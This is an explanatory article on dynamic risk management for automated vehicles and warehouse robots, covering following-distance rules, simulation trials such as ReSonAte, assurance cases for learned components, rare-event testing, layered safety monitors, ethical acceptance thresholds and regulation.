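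A threshold of 0.015 shows the mechanism but would be far too lax on a real road, since it accepts a possible collision in roughly one encounter out of 90. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022), Groß, Adler, Reich and colleagues assumed an acceptable uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 when a driver supervises the system and 1 in a million otherwise. With either value, the car in the example could never use the shorter distance, because the car ahead brakes hard in 1 per cent of cases even when no pedestrian is there. Predicting intentions can justify extra caution, but to go below the worst-case distance, a car needs evidence that the car ahead is physically unable to brake hard.

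Groß and colleagues examined evidence of this kind in a simulation of vehicles in a platoon at 60 to 80 km/h. A learned component estimates how much grip the leading vehicle has on the road. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the leader could then brake harder than expected. The paper compares several ways of dealing with the uncertainty, all using the RSS distance rule. In the simplest, the component supplies one grip value with its uncertainty, and the system substitutes the worst case if the uncertainty is too high. In a more refined design, the component supplies the uncertainty for every possible value, and the system picks a value that is just safe enough.

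With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the average required distance was 14.7 metres under the worst-case assumption. The simple design, which estimated the grip, reduced it to 12.6 metres, and the refined design, which used the full range of estimates, reduced it to 10.6. Letting the threshold for acceptable uncertainty depend on whether a driver was supervising reduced it only slightly further, to 10.4 metres. The paper's conclusion puts more weight on adapting this threshold to the situation, though the paper also acknowledges that ISO 26262 forbids dividing situations so finely that the required integrity drops inappropriately.

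With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best design saved about the same 4 metres, but from a distance of 33.4 metres. When the grip estimates were imprecise and the threshold was strict, the component brought no benefit in some situations.

These savings depend on the assumption that errors in the grip estimate follow a normal distribution, cut off at the physical limits. At a probability of 1 in a million, the safety margin extends almost five standard deviations from the expected value, where real measurements are scarce and large errors may be more common than the normal curve predicts. Counting errors, as the traffic-sign wrapper does, would avoid that assumption but require much more data. To show with 99.9 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 690,000 independent, error-free test cases for each group of conditions.

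## What the trials show and whether the risk model can be trusted

The shorter platooning distances came from a simulation, as did most of the other results that Reich and his partners have published on runtime risk assessment. The warehouse project with Hitachi came closest to a product.

### Trials by Reich's group and its partners

In 2021 Reich and colleagues ran the SINADRA software in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it estimated the risk that the car ahead would brake. They meant this as an example of how to use the component, and it shows that the four steps work together on simulated traffic. Checking whether the estimates are right would require comparing them with how often cars brake in the same situations.

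Hitachi's problem was that people and robots share the aisles. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022), which Reich co-wrote, lists the complete separation of people and robots as a drawback of existing safety concepts. The engineers first analysed how risks and capabilities vary in a warehouse. According to Fraunhofer IESE, they then built models that monitors evaluate during operation. A robot might use a worker's current task, or where people at that spot have walked before, to estimate how likely she is to step into its path.

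On this basis, Fraunhofer IESE predicted that robots would spend 20 per cent less time moving when people and robots travel in similar directions. The prediction doesn't cover workers who cross a robot's path, where a wrong guess about their intentions would do the most harm.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Infrastructure sensors for safe, automated forklifts* describes a separate study for Hitachi that took a different approach to crossing paths. Simulated forklifts that received data from sensors installed in the warehouse crossed an intersection in 30 per cent less time on average and avoided all collisions. The two percentages come from different situations, so they don't show which method is better. A sensor with a view round the corner detects the worker directly, so the forklift doesn't have to rely on a prediction of whether anyone is there. Installing such sensors at every blind corner is feasible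 in a warehouse but hardly in a city.

In August 2023 Rasmus Adler, who managed the LOPAAS project, said dynamic risk management worked very well in simple environments such as warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. Fraunhofer published his statement without measurements. LOPAAS was meant to extend the method to robotaxis and motorway driving by June 2024, but Adler said it still needed optimising for complex traffic. In the shuttle project, RRLab and IESE aimed to combine their prediction models and evaluate them in simulation and on a real bus, but the project description contains no results.

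Neither these trials nor Haupt's 2025 motorway simulation counted accidents in real operation, so they don't show that a vehicle with DRM injures fewer people than one with fixed margins.

### ReSonAte's estimates and simulated collisions

Researchers at Vanderbilt University compared runtime estimates with collisions, but only in simulation. Their method, *ReSonAte*, uses bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat can lead to an accident and what barriers might stop it. In the test, the threats were pedestrians and other vehicles in the car's path. The learned driving software was the first barrier, and a radar-based emergency brake was the second.

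The program multiplies the rate of each threat by the probability that the barriers fail in the current conditions. In an invented example, a vehicle blocks the lane once a minute, the driving software fails to slow down in 20 per cent of cases, and the emergency brake fails in 30 per cent of those, so the estimate is 0.06 collisions a minute.

The researchers derived the real failure probabilities from simulated runs, including 300 for the software's response to other vehicles. They tested the car in 46 CARLA scenes with varying rain and cloud, and with images that were too bright, blurred or partly blocked. Over 608 runs of about a minute each, the car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, or roughly 500 in ten hours.

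They then compared how probable the observed collisions were under the runtime estimates and under one fixed rate for all runs. They favoured the fixed rate by setting it to the true average, which no engineer would have known beforehand. The runtime estimates still did better, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but over 608 runs it means the runtime estimates made the outcome of a run only about 5 per cent more probable on average. Estimated rates above one collision a minute tended to be too high, which errs on the safe side.

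This is better evidence than a demonstration, because the comparison could have shown the estimates to be wrong. But a car fit for public roads would provide far fewer collisions to learn from than one that crashes every 72 seconds, and *ReSonAte* leaves rare events to future work.

The calculation also assumes that, under any given conditions, the barriers fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 cases, independence implies that both fail together once in a million. But if an unnoticed cause disables both once in 10,000 cases, the real rate is about 100 times higher. At *ReSonAte*'s collision rates, an error of that size would go unnoticed among the other failures.

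The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened one processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about half a metre during the shorter cycle and 4.3 metres during the longer one.

### A safety argument for the risk model

Before engineers let a risk model choose the following distance, they have to show at design time that the model is good enough, so they still need part of the static argument. They no longer have to assume how hard the car ahead can brake, but they do have to assume how accurate the model is.

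Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, including Reich, work out in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) how runtime measures can count in a design-time argument. Existing safety standards set no target probabilities for software, because software in the same state always responds to the same input in the same way. Kläs and colleagues want such targets for learned components, where some faults will almost certainly remain and engineers can estimate how often those faults will matter.

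Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. It fails dangerously if it overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The probability of this must stay below 0.002, and the engineers must show it with 99.99 per cent confidence. The table gives the highest failure rate that the tests may establish as more considerations enter the argument:

| Included in the argument | All test images labelled correctly | 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
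|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also: use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also: runtime detection of likely errors | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also: a GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

If the engineers rely only on test results, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images. A rate of 0.002 would allow 200 misses, but the engineers need a margin to reach the required confidence.

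The second row covers situations outside the intended conditions, such as a car crossing into France or a new design of stop sign. Nobody can test all of these, so the component is assumed to fail in every one. In the example, such situations have a probability of 0.0005, which uses up a quarter of the target.

Runtime measures recover some of this. In the test, a monitor flags 85 of about 200 dangerous errors, and at the required confidence the engineers may claim that it catches 30 per cent. The GPS check detects nearly all trips abroad, which make up half of the cases outside the intended conditions. But if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the engineers have to subtract 0.001, which cancels the entire gain from both measures.

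So a design-time argument can give runtime measures partial credit. The method runs into difficulty with stricter targets, such as the 1 in 100,000 that Groß and colleagues assumed. In the stop-sign example, use outside the intended conditions contributes about 25 in 100,000 even with the GPS check, however well the component does in its tests. The engineers would need other safeguards, such as a second source of information about the junction, to make a less demanding target acceptable for the component.

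More advanced detectors of unfamiliar input would not help with the calculation. Engineers would need a representative sample of all unfamiliar input to measure how much the detectors catch, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using them, but think it questionable to put a number on how much they catch. When the paper appeared, its proposal had not yet been tried on real applications.

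### Evidence about rare events

Engineers need about 30,000 encounters in which a risk model never seriously underestimates the danger to show with 95 per cent confidence that it makes this error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. This is because 0.9999 to the power 30,000 is just under 5 per cent. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000 encounters in total.

The encounters also have to meet two conditions set by Söhnlein and Saglietti. No test case may influence the selection or outcome of another, and each situation must appear as often in the test as in operation. Thirty thousand successive camera images from one foggy evening would meet neither condition. If the model behaves differently in fog, rain and darkness, the engineers may need a separate set of encounters for each.

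Testing alone cannot realistically show that a system meets very strict failure-rate targets. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that it would take about 115,000 years of testing to support a failure rate of one in a billion hours. They explain that makers of commercial aircraft can still justify such rates because they already have strong reasons to believe that a system has few or no critical faults, so they need less evidence from tests.

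Those reasons come from a thorough understanding of how the system works. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning. An assessor can at least question the tables of a Bayesian network, but few experts could tell from experience whether a rare event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and that difference may determine whether a safety argument holds.

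Data from vehicles in service could fill part of the gap. At a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in April 2024, which Reich attended, participants discussed starting from the confidence that a strong safety case provides and updating that confidence as the vehicles drive. Troubitsyna and colleagues, whose report attributes no view to any individual, point out that the calculation assumes identical software throughout, which may not be realistic. Participants also disagreed about the ethics. Some thought a manufacturer had to demonstrate driving without a safety driver before selling the car, while others wanted a safety driver on board for as long as the manufacturer was still building confidence.

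### How much caution the last layer brings back

Schneider and colleagues concede that parts of DRM, particularly risk prediction with AI-based models, may lack safety integrity. Ideally, the simpler mechanisms beneath DRM rarely have to intervene. But they are responsible for safety and still rely on worst-case assumptions, so they can bring back the caution that DRM was supposed to remove.

How much the last layer limits dynamic risk management (DRM) depends on what that layer enforces. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 20 metres per second and the car ahead can brake at 9 metres per second squared. If the last layer enforces the full 24.8 metres, the rear car can never follow at 13.7 metres, and DRM can only increase the distance when it detects danger.

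The 24.8 metres, however, is calculated for a rear car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the last layer is an emergency brake that reliably achieves 8 with the same response time, the formula gives 15.6 metres. DRM could then choose any distance between the two, and the emergency brake would still prevent a collision with the car ahead. If the risk estimate was wrong, the car would have to brake hard, which is unpleasant for the passengers and possibly dangerous for the car behind.

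This works only while the road has enough grip for the emergency brake. Since Schneider and colleagues expect capability assessment to reach high integrity, a trustworthy measurement of grip could become part of the last layer. There is no comparable measurement of what a pedestrian is about to do, so the last layer must keep its worst-case assumptions about people, and these are largely what RRLab blames for the poor availability of automated vehicles. DRM's gains look easier to defend where they depend on the machine and the road than where they depend on guessing intentions.

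The Dagstuhl participants saw a similar drawback. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, protecting learned components with classical ones seems to increase confidence, but it significantly reduces the benefit of a trained system's ability to generalise. Monitors may also restrict the system too much, and engineers still need principles for deciding what happens when a monitor and a learned component disagree. A rule-based monitor is unlikely to be possible for some learned components, and an AI-based monitor would make the safety argument even harder.

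Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers of guards, in which simpler guards check those that use AI and the last layer is conventionally engineered. They acknowledge that, for a self-driving car, it is difficult to build a guard that can perceive other vehicles without AI. An operator would want to know how often the last layer steps in and how much delay this causes, and finding out would require a trial of the complete architecture.

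### Who decides what risk is acceptable

A car that estimates a 2 per cent probability of hard braking still needs a threshold before it can act on the estimate. Adler treats the choice of threshold as an ethical question. An autonomous system has to balance risks and benefits itself, and the abstract of his SafeTRANS talk, *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement*, describes how it does this as part of its "artificial morality". According to the abstract, researchers still have to find methods to align this morality with the values of individuals and society.

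In the Risk Management Core, which Salem and colleagues developed with Reich, engineers estimate the risk of hazardous events, compare it with acceptance criteria, and add safety measures until the remaining risk is low enough. Salem and colleagues regard the criteria as something for society to negotiate and leave them out of their work. EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which they quote, requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the criteria.

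Kläs and colleagues propose two criteria. The system must meet a numerical target, such as automated vehicles causing less harm than human drivers, and its risk must also be as low as reasonably practicable. The second criterion can count for or against DRM. If a vehicle can easily recognise that a situation is unusually dangerous, its maker has little excuse for ignoring the information. But if a long following distance has almost no drawback on an empty road, a shorter one is hard to justify there, even when the total risk stays within the target.

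An average can also hide who bears the risk. If a shuttle passes closer to pedestrians whenever it rates the danger as low, its passengers arrive sooner, but the pedestrians bear the risk that the rating is wrong. Troubitsyna and colleagues doubt that a statistical average is enough, partly because risk can be transferred from one group of people to another.

The system should also not make certain comparisons. Salem and colleagues cite the German ethics commission on automated driving, which in 2017 ruled out distinctions by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents. A risk model that predicts worse injuries in older people could make such a distinction without anyone intending it, so engineers need to check how the severity ratings affect the choice of manoeuvre.

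### Standards and regulation

Standards such as ISO 3691-4:2020 already restrict a warehouse vehicle's maximum speed based on the potential hazards in its current zone, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*. DRM would go further by letting software relax the limit within a zone when it estimates that a worker is unlikely to turn round.

When Schneider and colleagues wrote early in 2024, the EU's new machinery rules were due to cover autonomous mobile machinery, and standardisation bodies were still writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Schneider and colleagues wanted new standards to take account of the questions that DRM raises, and the LOPAAS partners intended to contribute their results. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements. If no harmonised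 standard covers its method, the manufacturer has to justify the method in its own safety argument, including the probabilities in the risk model.
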